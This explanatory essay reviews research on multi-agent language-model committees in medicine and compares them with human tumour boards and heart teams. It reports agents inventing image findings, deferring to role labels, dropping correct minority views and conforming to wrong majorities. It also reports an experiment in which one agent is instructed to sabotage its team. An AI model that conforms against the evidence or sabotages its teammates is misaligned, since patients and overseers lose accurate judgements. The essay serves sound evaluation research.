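Physicians checked the auditor on 400 instances, with 20 that it had flagged and 20 that it had not for each type of failure. Three physicians judged each instance and the majority decided. They upheld 152 of the 200 flags, so about one flag in four was a false alarm, and they found six failures that the auditor had missed. The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real failures caught, was 0.845 out of 1. Its specificity was 0.808, meaning it did not flag about 81% of the instances in which the physicians saw no failure.

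The six misses matter more than their number suggests, because the test used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged instances. For invented observations, the physicians upheld 13 of 20 flags and found two failures among the 20 unflagged instances. In the full audit, the auditor flagged this failure in only about 10% of checks. If the test's proportions held there, about 7% of checks would be correct flags and 9% would be missed failures. Two misses are far too few for a firm estimate, but the auditor may under-report invented observations while over-reporting most other failures.

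The paper gives two rates for each failure. The per-audit rate is the share of individual checks that produced a flag, and the per-case rate is the share of cases with at least one flag. Suppose each case includes three reviews, each with an 87% chance of merely repeating earlier views. If the reviews are independent, all three will avoid repetition in only about 0.2% of cases, so the per-case rate will be close to 100%.

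| Failure | Share of cases | Share of checks | Flags that physicians upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented observations | 16.63% | 10.40% | 13 of 20 |
| Ignoring the image or the question | 4.59% | 2.83% | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong specialties for the case | 22.71% | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| Missing specialist reasoning | 42.73% | 17.73% | 12 of 20 |
| Repetition of first views | 98.42% | 86.89% | 17 of 20 |
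| Unresolved conflicts | 9.33% | 8.39% | 14 of 20 |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 26.97% | 13 of 20 |
| Minority suppression | 5.11% | 4.67% | 14 of 20 |
| Ignored contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% | 4.71% | 17 of 20 |
| Unexplained changes of answer between rounds | 18.53% | 14.55% | 16 of 20 |

The rows cover different sets of cases, because not every design has every step. For example, MDAgents has no stage at which an agent returns to its earlier view, so the auditor never checked it for repetition. A committee can also be flagged for bad reasoning and still choose the right answer.

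### Invented observations

A consultation can go wrong as soon as an agent reads the case. In 16.63% of cases, at least one agent reported something that the case did not contain. This was much more common with images (36% of VQA-RAD cases) than with text (3.5% of MedQA cases).

One PathVQA question asked whether a photograph showed part of the temporal bone, which it did. An agent in the MAC design chose the right option but described a white specimen label as a "surgical clamp" and mistook the post-mortem photograph for one of an operation. No agent corrected these errors in the discussion, and the committee unanimously chose the wrong option. Checking only the first agent's answer would not have revealed the problem, because that answer was correct.

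False observations also became more common in later rounds. On VQA-RAD, the share of checks with a flag rose from 23% in the first round to 33% in the second and 35% in the third. This may be partly because agents build on one another's descriptions instead of returning to the image. But harder images are also more likely to need a second round, so the rise doesn't prove that false observations spread. The temporal bone case is better evidence of spreading, although it is only one case.

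Hospital teams also make factual mistakes, and members who have not met the patient can't check a colleague's description. The agents in an AI committee all have the image and could look again, so their failure to do so is easier to fix. Zhu and colleagues recommend correcting the error and starting again, because more discussion would rest on the same mistake.

The rate depends heavily on the model. With images, the auditor flagged 58% of cases for Qwen-3VL and 8% for Gemini-3-Flash. The 8% may be too low, because Gemini-3-Flash was also the auditor. If it misread a scan when acting as an agent, it may have misread it the same way when auditing and not flagged the error.

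### Specialists without specialist reasoning

A committee can also start without the specialty it needs. MedAgents and MDAgents choose their own members, and the auditor judged at least one choice unsuitable in 22.71% of their cases. The figure was 79% on pathology images. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents recruited radiology, internal medicine and surgery agents but no pathologist, whom a British cancer meeting would have needed in order to start.

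It is unclear how much this harms an AI committee, since a "pathologist" agent would have been the same model with a different prompt.

Even suitable roles often made little difference to what agents wrote. In 42.73% of cases, at least one agent gave a generic response where the auditor expected specialist reasoning. One question was whether a tumour was bloody. The correct answer was no, but the internal medicine agent said yes because the specimen looked "reddish" and "moist", without considering blood vessels or signs of bleeding.

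This measure is one of the weakest in the audit. Physicians upheld only 12 of the 20 flags they checked. The auditor's instructions also give "red" as an example of a generic description, as opposed to "erythematous with irregular borders". An agent could therefore avoid a flag by using more technical language without understanding the image any better.

The committee design had a large effect on the result. The auditor flagged 91% of HealthcareAgent cases, compared with 15% of MAC cases and 17% of ReConcile cases. HealthcareAgent includes reviewers for ethics and emergencies, which may have little specialist input to offer on an exam question. MAC and ReConcile don't assign specialties, so the auditor presumably applied a less demanding standard to their agents. These figures therefore don't show that removing specialist roles improves the reasoning.

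An AI committee gives each specialist agent a turn, but the agent may add nothing beyond what a general doctor would say. Hospital teams have almost the opposite problem, since nurses and psychologists may have relevant knowledge but stay silent.

### Repetition and correct first answers

The most common failure in the audit, and the hardest to interpret, was agents repeating earlier views without adding evidence or correcting anything. At least one agent did this in 98.42% of cases overall and in every MedAgents case.

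A PubMedQA case shows how this can do harm. The question was whether ultrasound before the procedure makes it easier to insert a tube into the jugular vein. In the study, ultrasound made no difference for 188 patients whose vein was visible and helped the other 52. The best answer was therefore "maybe", but three MedAgents specialists based their answer of "yes" only on the smaller group. A radiology agent reviewed their conclusion and agreed, repeating the result for the 52 patients and adding general remarks about good practice.

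But an agent that has answered correctly has little reason to say something new. If a patient has a harmless cyst and the first analysis recommends no treatment, a good reviewer may agree and add nothing. That would still be a failure under the definition.

Comparing easy and hard questions helps to separate the two explanations. If agents repeated themselves mainly because they were right, they should do so much less on questions that they usually get wrong. Working alone, the four text models averaged about 90% on MedQA and 41% on MedXpertQA. The repetition rate was 91% of checks on MedQA and 86% on MedXpertQA. The small difference suggests that agents repeat themselves largely regardless of whether they are right. (How well single models do against committees is a separate question.)

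The committee's instructions probably contribute. A reviewer who is given a finished report and asked to agree or disagree has little encouragement to reopen the case. Reviews can still be useful. In another PubMedQA case, on inserting breathing tubes in helicopters, a ReConcile agent first answered that the setting did not impair the procedure. On review, it noted that the study covered only 30 attempts and that two tubes had gone into the gullet, and it considered speed as well as success. It changed its answer, and the committee got the question right.

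In a hospital meeting, a member can break the repetition by mentioning a fact the others don't have. The agents in this audit all had the same material, so they could make a useful second contribution only by looking at it again, which they seldom did.

### The synthesiser and the radiologist

Surgeons dominate many hospital meetings by talking more than others. In an AI committee, the synthesiser can favour one agent even when every agent has an equal turn. In 28.76% of cases, the auditor flagged authority bias, which means accepting a claim because of the speaker's role without checking it against the case.

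In one of these cases, a committee examined a CT scan of the pelvis. Two specialist agents still chose option A in the second round, while the agent with the radiology label chose B. The synthesiser followed the radiology agent and gave B as the final answer.

In a hospital, it might well be sensible to follow the radiologist, who has spent years learning to read scans, writes a report on them and has to answer for mistakes. Surgeons also have influence for good reason, since they will perform the operation and take responsibility for it, although their power over careers can silence junior colleagues. The radiology agent had no such training or responsibility. It was the same model as the other two agents, given the same scan under a different label.

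Following the majority isn't reliable either. In a VQA-RAD case, the question was whether the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly said that they were, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The synthesiser noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose the majority answer. The other synthesiser had followed the label against the majority. Both should have looked at the image again.

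The audit's definition of authority bias also covers failures that don't involve a choice between speakers. In one MedXpertQA case, an infant was well at birth and became ill after starting baby food. Paediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar from milk, and the synthesiser stressed that "all three specialists" agreed. But a newborn with galactosaemia would have become ill on milk, and the timing pointed to fructose intolerance. No agent had proposed this, so the synthesiser could not have reached the right answer just by ignoring the agents' specialty labels and needed to check the diagnosis against the infant's history.

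The results for MAC also cast doubt on the measure. The auditor flagged authority bias in 25% of MAC's cases, even though all its agents are general medical experts and none has a specialist title to defer to. Specialist labels therefore can't explain all the authority bias flags. Some of MAC's flags may concern supervisors who accepted an agent's claim without checking it, or who preferred the longest and most technical reply, which the definition also includes.

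The audit also doesn't show that a label caused any particular decision. The auditor judges the reasons a synthesiser writes down, and a model can write "radiology supports this" after choosing an answer for other reasons. Only an experiment that swaps the labels could show whether they caused the decisions. Even the physicians found these cases hard to judge, with agreement of only 0.48 on the same kind of scale as before.

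Authority bias was also uncommon in some settings. On text questions, the auditor flagged it in about 3% of cases with GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 34% with the much smaller Qwen-3. On images, the rate ranged from 23% with GPT-5.2 to 64% with GLM-4.6V. A developer who uses a strong model on written cases may therefore see very little authority bias, at least on questions like these.

### Why authority bias rises with each round

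The rate of authority bias nearly doubled from the first synthesis to the third. Zhu and colleagues think that synthesisers increasingly treat earlier discussion as if somebody had already checked it against the case. The numbers of checks suggest another explanation:

| Synthesis | Checks | Authority bias, all questions | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,802 | 35.30% | 12% | 59% |
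| Second | 310 | 63.23% | 40% | 87% |
| Third | 96 | 68.75% | 46% | 92% |

Nearly all these checks come from ColaCare and MedAgents, which stop as soon as every agent agrees. Only about 6% of their cases reached a second synthesis and 2% a third. These cases were probably harder, because the agents had failed to settle them. They also gave the synthesiser more reason to prefer one speaker to another, since it has no dispute to settle by rank when everyone gives the same answer for good reasons.

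Some simple forms of this selection can't explain the rise. Image questions made up about half the checks in every round. Qwen-3 became more common among the text questions, but this had little effect. If the second-round cases had kept the first-round rates for their model and question type, the auditor would have flagged about 37% of them instead of the actual 63%. The flagged share also rose within MedAgents alone, from 42% to 70% and then 72%.

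The cases that reached a second synthesis may still have been those with harder individual questions. The best check would be to look up how often the auditor flagged the first syntheses of these 310 cases. If the rate was already around 60%, further discussion added almost nothing to it. A rate near 35% would support the idea that repeated rounds make synthesisers more deferential. The logs are public, so other researchers could do this without running new consultations.

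The same caution applies to hospitals. Members have more reason to defer when the answer isn't obvious, so a comparison of easy and difficult cases will tend to show more deference in the difficult ones.

### Correct views that the committee dropped

Minority suppression can occur only when some agents have the right answer and a majority has a wrong one. The reported rate of 5.11% is a share of all cases, including those in which the agents agreed or the majority was right. If a correct minority appeared in 10% of cases, the committees would have dropped about half of the correct minority views they had. The paper doesn't report how often such a minority appeared, so the actual proportion could be higher or lower.

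The rate was about 4% at the first synthesis and between 17% and 19% at the synthesis and decision steps of later rounds. Selection probably also explains part of this rise, because later rounds contain more disagreement. The VQA-RAD case about the patient's brain is a clear example of the failure, because the synthesiser recorded the correct view before rejecting it.

In hospital team meetings, a minority who are correct may never speak up, because they are short of time or reluctant to contradict a senior colleague. An AI committee whose members first answer separately records the minority view almost automatically. If that view is lost, it happens when the synthesiser combines the answers, so a clinician who can read the original answers may be able to recover it.

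Agreement on an answer can also hide a disagreement about the reasons. In one case, three MedAgents specialists chose the same option about lymph nodes in cancer of the oesophagus but used incompatible rules for which nodes counted as distant. The synthesiser described this as a difference in terminology, and the shared answer was wrong. In a hospital, a similar confusion about staging could affect the next decision even if the team happened to recommend the right treatment this time.

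### What exam questions leave out

Every question in the audit has one correct option, whereas real patients have long records and test results that change. The audit also omits patient preferences, so a committee could pass all ten checks and still recommend major surgery to a patient who would refuse it.

The overall rates are also averages across the models and designs that Zhu and colleagues chose. Including another small model would have raised many of these rates, and leaving out Qwen would have lowered them. The exception is repetition, which had a per-case rate above 94% for every model. The audit is most useful for identifying where committees go wrong, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often a particular hospital's system would do so.

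### Experiments on conformity

The audit observed discussions without changing them, so it can't show what an agent would have answered if the others had disagreed. Conformity experiments can show this, because researchers get a model's answer to a question, then show it other participants' answers and see whether its answer changes.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of tests for conformity in groups of language-model agents. The paper describes agents giving up correct judgements to agree with the majority, even on simple problems. According to the summary in *CONCAT* (2026), the same study found that larger models conformed less. *CONCAT* also summarises another study, which found that repeating a wrong answer could lead a model away from the right one, though models that were confident in their first answers tended to resist.

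*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which participants went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of critical trials. Each model sees seven other participants give the same wrong answer before it responds. In the basic version, the participants are identified only by number, and the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Other versions add identity labels or an ally who breaks the unanimity. The paper calls the behaviour it studies "identity-dependent conformity".

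If models do give more weight to others of their own kind, as they do according to that paper's title, they should give them less. Seven copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven different models. A person in Asch's experiment might conform to avoid embarrassment, or because seven other people seemed unlikely to be wrong. An agent has no reputation to protect, and if the other agents are copies of it, their agreement also gives it little reason to conform.

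*CONCAT* criticises the earlier experiments for relying on unanimous groups or controlled opposition, when agents in practice receive a mixture of right and wrong answers. This criticism is fair for committees that use several models, but a unanimous wrong group is more realistic for a committee built from one model. In the audit, about 94% of ColaCare and MedAgents cases ended after a single round.

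Agents don't always move towards the initial majority, either. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that discussed whether spiders approach people. At first, four gave the correct answer and three the wrong one, all with confidence between 55% and 63%. One of the three suggested that spiders might look for shelter near large objects. Over the next rounds, the agents repeated this idea and came to treat it as more credible, despite little evidence for it. By the end, they had reached a wrong consensus. One agent that had begun with the correct answer at 63% confidence gave the wrong one at 80%.

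The paper attributes this outcome to strong pressure to conform in highly connected networks, where each agent sees many of the others' answers. Something similar happened with the "surgical clamp" in the audit, where a plausible description entered the discussion and was repeated instead of checked. Someone reading only the final round could not tell that most of the agents had started with the right answer. Committees should therefore keep each agent's first answer, with its reasons, alongside the final one.

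## When the team is told who the expert is

A committee built from copies of one model has no real expert, whatever roles its agents play. Some committees have members who know more than the rest, because the developer mixes strong and weak models or because one agent has information the others lack. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams make good use of their best member, and whether telling them who that is helps.

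### Four agents, four rounds and a vote

Each team in the main experiments has four agents. They answer separately, share their answers in random order, and discuss the problem for four rounds. Each then gives a final answer, and the majority answer becomes the team's. No agent has an assigned role or chairs the discussion. Unlike the voting agents in MedAgents, these agents can see what they said earlier.

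Three of the tasks come from research on people. In Moon Survival, the team has crash-landed on the moon and ranks 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is a similar task set after a fire on a yacht. The researchers compare each ranking with an official one, from NASA or the US Coast Guard, and add up the differences. For example, an item that the team ranks sixth but is second on the official list adds four points of error. The third task is a hidden profile about a student election. To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent all the official reasoning or hidden facts.

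The other five tasks each used 100 questions from a standard test of language models, and the models already differed in ability on these tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 29% right on its own, while its three teammates (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini) each got between 12.5% and 15%.

### What the gap of 41% measures

The relative synergy gap is the share of the best available performance that a team loses. If *B* is the best available accuracy and *T* is the team's, the gap is (*B* − *T*) / *B*. For rankings, where a lower score is better, it is the team's extra error divided by the expert's error.

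On the five model tests, *B* is the share of questions that at least one of the four models answered correctly, not the accuracy of the best single model. A team would score *B* if it always picked the right member. On Humanity's Last Exam, *B* was 47.5% and the team scored 28%, so the gap was (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41%. The team scored only one percentage point lower than GPT-5 alone.

| Test | Best single model | Team without the expert's name | Team with the expert's name | At least one model right | Gap without the name | Gap with the name |
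|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad exam questions) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

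The paper's conclusion gives the range of 6.3% to 41.1% as the loss of teams that knew who their expert was. In fact, it comes from teams that did not know. Teams that knew had gaps of 3.7% to 24.2%, and they beat their best single model on four of the five tests. (With 100 questions per test, differences of a point or two could easily be chance.)

Hospital developers are unlikely to see gains this large from naming an expert, because nobody could tell a real committee which model is right about a new patient. Pappu and colleagues used the answer key to choose the expert separately for each question. If only one model had answered correctly, that model was the expert, so naming it gave the team a strong hint. In one prompt, they also told agents that the expert's first answer "is known to be correct".

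A team can do worse than its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows and doesn't follow them. Pappu and colleagues measure the first failure by how much the team improves when it is told who the expert is, and the second by how far it still falls short of the expert. They conclude that the second is the main problem, but their figures for the model tests don't support this. On SimpleQA, naming the expert raised the team's score by nine points and left it 2.3 points below the expert. Failing to identify the expert was also the larger problem on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

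Agents may also fail to learn from experience who the expert is. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row which of two peers would get a task. Agents usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents gain influence through signs such as confidence and early agreement with the others. An expert who alone knows the answer will lack that early agreement.

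### Compromise on the moon

The ranking tasks give much better support for the conclusion that teams fail to use a known expert. On Moon Survival, the expert alone had an average error of about 15. The team's error was about 25, whether or not it knew who the expert was. The researchers also spread the official information across all four agents and told the team who knew about which items. This is closer to a hospital meeting, where the radiologist knows the scan and the pathologist knows the tissue.

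| Relative synergy gap | One expert, unnamed | One expert, named | Several experts, unnamed | Several experts, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 79% | 82% | 113% | 110% |
| Lost at Sea | 56% | 59% | 50% | 42% |
| Student election | 99% | 74% | 66% | 17% |

Telling the team who the experts were helped considerably in the election task when each agent was the expert on one candidate, but it made no clear difference on the two survival tasks.

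Discussion does not seem to distort the information. When all four agents had the official reasoning, the team's error on Moon Survival was 16, close to a single expert's. The team did worse when three of the four agents knew less.

Transcripts suggest that the teams went wrong by compromising with the expert. In one Moon Survival discussion, the other agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert objected that the team was on the light side of the moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent called these points valid but then proposed eighth place as a compromise. The agents' instructions were to start from the expert's ranking and avoid "compromising or averaging".

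Pappu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label such moves in about 30 discussions of each task. Teams in which the other agents compromised more had larger gaps on Moon Survival (a correlation of 0.55) and in the election (0.69), and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. There was no clear relationship on Lost at Sea. The correlations are consistent with the transcripts, but the analysis pools teams built from two models, so they could arise partly because one model both compromises more and ranks items worse.

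Naming the expert may also have worked better on the model tests because they left less room for compromise. A team can put a heater halfway between two members' ranks, but it can't answer halfway between options A and C. Only some medical decisions allow compromise. Even then, a blend of two treatment plans, like the pair of drugs in the first MedAgents report, may be a treatment neither specialist would prescribe.

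The models also differ. All the ranking results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, while most of the model tests used stronger ones. These small models could follow an expert if the instructions were extreme enough. An automated search for better prompts produced one that told agents the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. With that prompt, the error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. This closed two-thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, but left the other three agents with almost nothing to do.

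Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that larger teams did worse on all three ranking tasks, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and the gap. But every team had only one expert, so the expert's share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth as teams grew. In a hospital team, by contrast, an extra member usually brings their own specialty.

### How people treat a known expert

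Pappu and colleagues contrast their agents with human groups, which they say reliably perform at the expert's level once they know who the expert is. They cite two papers by Yetton and Bottger from the early 1980s and Bonner, Baumann and Dalal's *The effects of member expertise on group decision-making and performance* (2002). They did not run their own experiment with people, so part of the contrast could come from differences in the tasks or in how the groups learned who the expert was.

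The laboratory groups in this kind of research were quite unlike hospital teams. Bottger and Yetton, for example, gave the moon task to 169 managers and 207 business students in *Improving Group Performance by Training in Individual Problem Solving*. Because the moon task has an official answer, researchers can score everybody's ranking and announce who did best. Hospitals have no official answer for most treatment plans. A team can tell from job titles who should interpret the scan, but not whose judgement about frail patients has been most reliable.

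The person who knows most may not have the power to decide. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that groups did badly when members learned how well each of them had performed and the worst performer then received the power to decide. Giving the worst performer power did not cause the harm by itself. A hospital that published its doctors' track records but left the same people in charge could therefore make its meetings worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

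There is little evidence from workplaces. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) cite field studies in which members of steeper hierarchies learned less from their differences. Volmer and Sonnentag (2011) found almost no research on what experts do for real teams. So the claim that people use a known expert well is much better supported for groups of students and managers than for a tumour board.

### Too much trust in labels, too little in knowledge

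The agents in Pappu and colleagues' study gave a real expert too little weight, whereas synthesisers in Zhu and colleagues' audit often accepted claims because of the speaker's role. These findings are compatible because a role label such as "radiology" doesn't justify extra trust, while the expert in the moon task really has better information. A team therefore loses accuracy whenever it withholds trust from that expert. An agent that gives every label moderate weight will underrate real experts and still give unearned trust to agents that only have the label.

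Experiments that separate labels from correctness suggest that models do roughly this. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that nine others had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On one set of questions, the models followed a wrong answer 39% of the time when it was attributed to human experts and 15.5% when it was attributed to other language models. This difference may partly explain why the moon teams resisted. "Radiology" suggests a human profession, whereas "Agent 2" is plainly another piece of software, even if the prompt calls it the best performer.

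Labels can still influence how agents respond to each other. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adding a safety credential to a wrong majority raised conformity from 13.3% to 23.5%.

Models seem to be swayed more by how many peers agree than by a peer's title. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed with one another, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6%, while making all six peers agree on a wrong answer raised it to 62.9%. If three agents share a view that differs from a named expert's, their agreement will probably have more influence than the expert's title.

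The way the committee decides also matters. A synthesiser that trusts a label can settle the case alone, whereas in a vote among four, a named expert needs the support of one other member for a tie and two for a majority. A team that trusted its expert could still vote the same way as the expert. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one agent extra facts, give the title of expert either to that agent or to another, and let either a synthesiser or a vote decide.

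A colleague's title may matter less when the reviewer checks the evidence. *EAIR* (2026) describes 480 trials in which an agent reviewed a colleague's wrong conclusion. The wording was the same in every trial, but the colleague could be a vice-president with power over the reviewer's staffing, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent without a title. The outcome depended on whether the reviewer opened the underlying records, not on the colleague's title.

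### Protection against a bad member

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible survival ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the teams' results barely suffered. The researchers think the other agents diluted the saboteur's view, just as agents in other teams diluted the expert's. The result is based on three runs per condition. These teams also had no expert, so the study didn't test both effects in the same team.

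The worst possible ranking is also easy to recognise as bad, but a plausible mistake, like the "surgical clamp" in the audit, can still spread. Outvoting also doesn't help if most members are wrong.

A committee told to copy its expert would lose this protection whenever the expert was wrong. Suppose three agents are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, so their majority is right on 65%. Copying a fourth agent labeled the expert is better only if that agent is right more than 65% of the time. Developers can measure each model's accuracy on past cases with known outcomes, which is much harder to do with doctors. Qu and colleagues likewise recommend basing an agent's extra weight on its past reliability instead of a label.

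### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the named-expert test on the models of late 2026. The closest work, by some of the same researchers, is *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. In negotiations, a scripted teammate pressed for its preferred split and threatened to leave. The leading models asked what the teammate needed in 99% of runs, then accepted its weaker offer in 81%.

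Giving way is less clearly a fault in these negotiations than in the moon task, because the deals preserved most of the value available to both sides. But it suggests that the tendency to accommodate others has persisted through several generations of models. The same models did much better at getting a teammate to share a fact whose importance the teammate had missed, passing 88% of those tests.

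Other studies of mixed teams disagree about whether weaker members do harm. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), the best model, a version of Gemini, did better in discussion with copies of itself than mixed groups did. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that mixed pairs of small models did worse than the better model's own team in six of eight comparisons, though from a single run. In *AgentFugue* (2026), by contrast, four different models working on long search tasks shared their findings through a common hub without having to negotiate a joint ranking, and every model improved. A medical committee could try the same approach, with weaker agents searching the record for relevant facts and the model with the best measured accuracy making the recommendation.

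## The same patient before different committees

A hospital normally takes a patient's case to one team, so nobody finds out what another team would have said. In *Multicentre evaluation of multidisciplinary team meeting agreement on diagnosis*, Walsh, Wells and colleagues (2016) gave the same 70 cases to seven teams in seven countries. The patients had diffuse lung disease, a large group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Each team had at least one clinician, one radiologist and one pathologist.

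Each member first worked alone, listing the diagnoses they considered possible and dividing 100% among them. The team then met, went through all the material and produced a joint list in the same form.

No test gives a definitive diagnosis of these diseases. Glenn, Troy and Corte explain in *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion* (2022) that international guidelines treat the team's diagnosis as the gold standard, and that researchers therefore use agreement between teams as a proxy for accuracy. The proxy is imperfect because seven teams can agree and all be wrong.

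### What kappa measures

The teams' first-choice diagnoses agreed with a kappa of 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teams agree on 60% of patients but would agree on 20% by chance if each assigned diagnoses at random at its usual rates. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.50. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

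Walsh and colleagues measured agreement on individual diseases with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close. They converted each team's percentages to a five-point scale, from 0 (not on the list) to 4 (certain). Teams that rate a disease 90% and 60% likely are one point apart, and a team that leaves it off the list is three points from the team at 90%.

| Disease | Weighted kappa between teams |
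|---|---|
| Lung disease from an autoimmune condition, such as rheumatoid arthritis | 0.73 |
| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (progressive scarring with no known cause) | 0.71 |
| Non-specific interstitial pneumonia | 0.42 |
| Hypersensitivity pneumonitis (a reaction to something inhaled) | 0.29 |

The low figure for hypersensitivity pneumonitis matters because its chronic form can look just like idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis on a CT scan. Drugs that slow scarring are the standard treatment for the latter, while many of the other diseases respond to drugs that suppress the immune system. Glenn and colleagues add that some teams follow the guidelines strictly, while others pick a practical diagnosis that lets treatment start. Teams may therefore disagree partly because they use diagnoses for different purposes.

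Meeting as a team made people more confident. When teams ranked idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis as the most likely diagnosis, they thought it more than 65% likely in 77% of cases, compared with 65% of cases for clinicians alone and 66% for radiologists alone. To see whether this confidence was justified, Walsh and colleagues checked how well each diagnosis predicted patients' outcomes. The team's diagnosis predicted them better than the clinician's in five of the seven teams and better than the radiologist's in four. These differences weren't statistically significant, so the evidence that meeting increased confidence is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

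### Cancer boards and heart teams

In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues (2020) added ten lung cancer patients, chosen because their cases were difficult, to the weekly meetings of eleven Dutch tumour boards. On average, a pair of boards agreed on the type of treatment for 57% of patients. Choosing at random among the four treatment types would give 25% agreement, so kappa is (0.573 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.43. For one patient, a 49-year-old woman who had been coughing up blood, seven boards wanted to give drugs or radiation first and then reconsider surgery, and four recommended chemotherapy with radiation as the whole treatment.

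These patients all eventually had surgery, so the pathologists' findings give the correct stage of each cancer, which the lung disease study lacked. All eleven boards agreed about the lymph nodes in two patients and were right about one. In the other, every board judged that the cancer had reached only the nodes close to the lung, but the pathologists also found it in nodes in the middle of the chest. The boards had all seen the same scans and reports, which presumably misled them. They didn't necessarily regard such judgements as final, since for eight of the ten patients more than half the boards asked for a further invasive test of the nodes in the middle of the chest.

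*The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025) shows an especially sharp contrast between agreement inside a board and agreement among boards. The researchers sent five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. They told every board that the patient was fit and wanted the most intensive treatment, so the recommendations couldn't differ because boards had different information about the patient's health or wishes. In the median case, only a third of boards chose the most common recommendation. Yet the boards rated the consensus among their own members at 9.5 out of 10.

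The 21 boards made 18 different recommendations for a 69-year-old man with a tumour behind the knee, including one for amputation. Many of the others differed only in the order of treatments or in whether to heat the tumour as well. When Roohani and colleagues ignored such details, the median share of boards choosing the most popular plan rose to 48%. They also describe a British study of sarcomas at the back of the abdomen that found more substantial disagreement. In 11 of 21 cases, some centres recommended surgery to cure the patient and others recommended palliative care.

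Roohani and colleagues attribute the disagreement between boards to local routine and a shortage of trials comparing one order of treatment with another. They can't prove that routine plays a part, but it would explain why members who work together every week agree so readily. None of these studies asked patients what they expect. A patient who hears that the board was almost unanimous would probably be surprised to learn that most other boards would have planned something else.

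Missing facts also cause some of the disagreement. In *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*, Danish specialists reassessed 15 difficult cases in groups with their usual colleagues. The groups agreed completely on only three, and they differed over treatment mainly because the files had too little information about how fit the patients were.

Heart teams, which choose between stents, bypass surgery and drugs, sometimes reach more than moderate agreement. In *Optimal Heart Team Protocol to Improve Revascularization Decisions*, Ma, Lin and colleagues randomly divided 16 specialists into four teams and gave them 101 patients. Kappa for the treatment decision was 0.58. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* reports a kappa of 0.82 for an earlier trial, SYNTAX III.

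A team may also make a different recommendation when it discusses the same patient again. In *Implementation and consistency of Heart Team decision-making in complex coronary revascularisation*, a heart team discussed 40 cases again after about nine months, using the same data, and repeated its original recommendation in 80% of them. Since one team's recommendations vary this much, different teams are unlikely to agree on every patient.

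### Noise and shared error

An AI committee can give different recommendations on the same file minutes apart, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness. Zhu and colleagues' audit ran each combination of question, design and model once, so it doesn't measure this variation (agents changing their answers between rounds of one discussion is a separate matter). A developer could measure it with the method used in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, which put each tumour board case to ChatGPT-5 three times in a day, in separate conversations, and compared the core recommendations.

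A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Two models could each score 70% on an exam in different ways. The first has a 70% chance of getting each question right, independently on each run. The second gets the same 70% of questions right on every run and always misses the rest. If each model answers every question five times and the majority answer counts, the first model's score rises to about 84%. The second model's score stays at 70%, because voting reduces random errors but can't correct an error that every run repeats.

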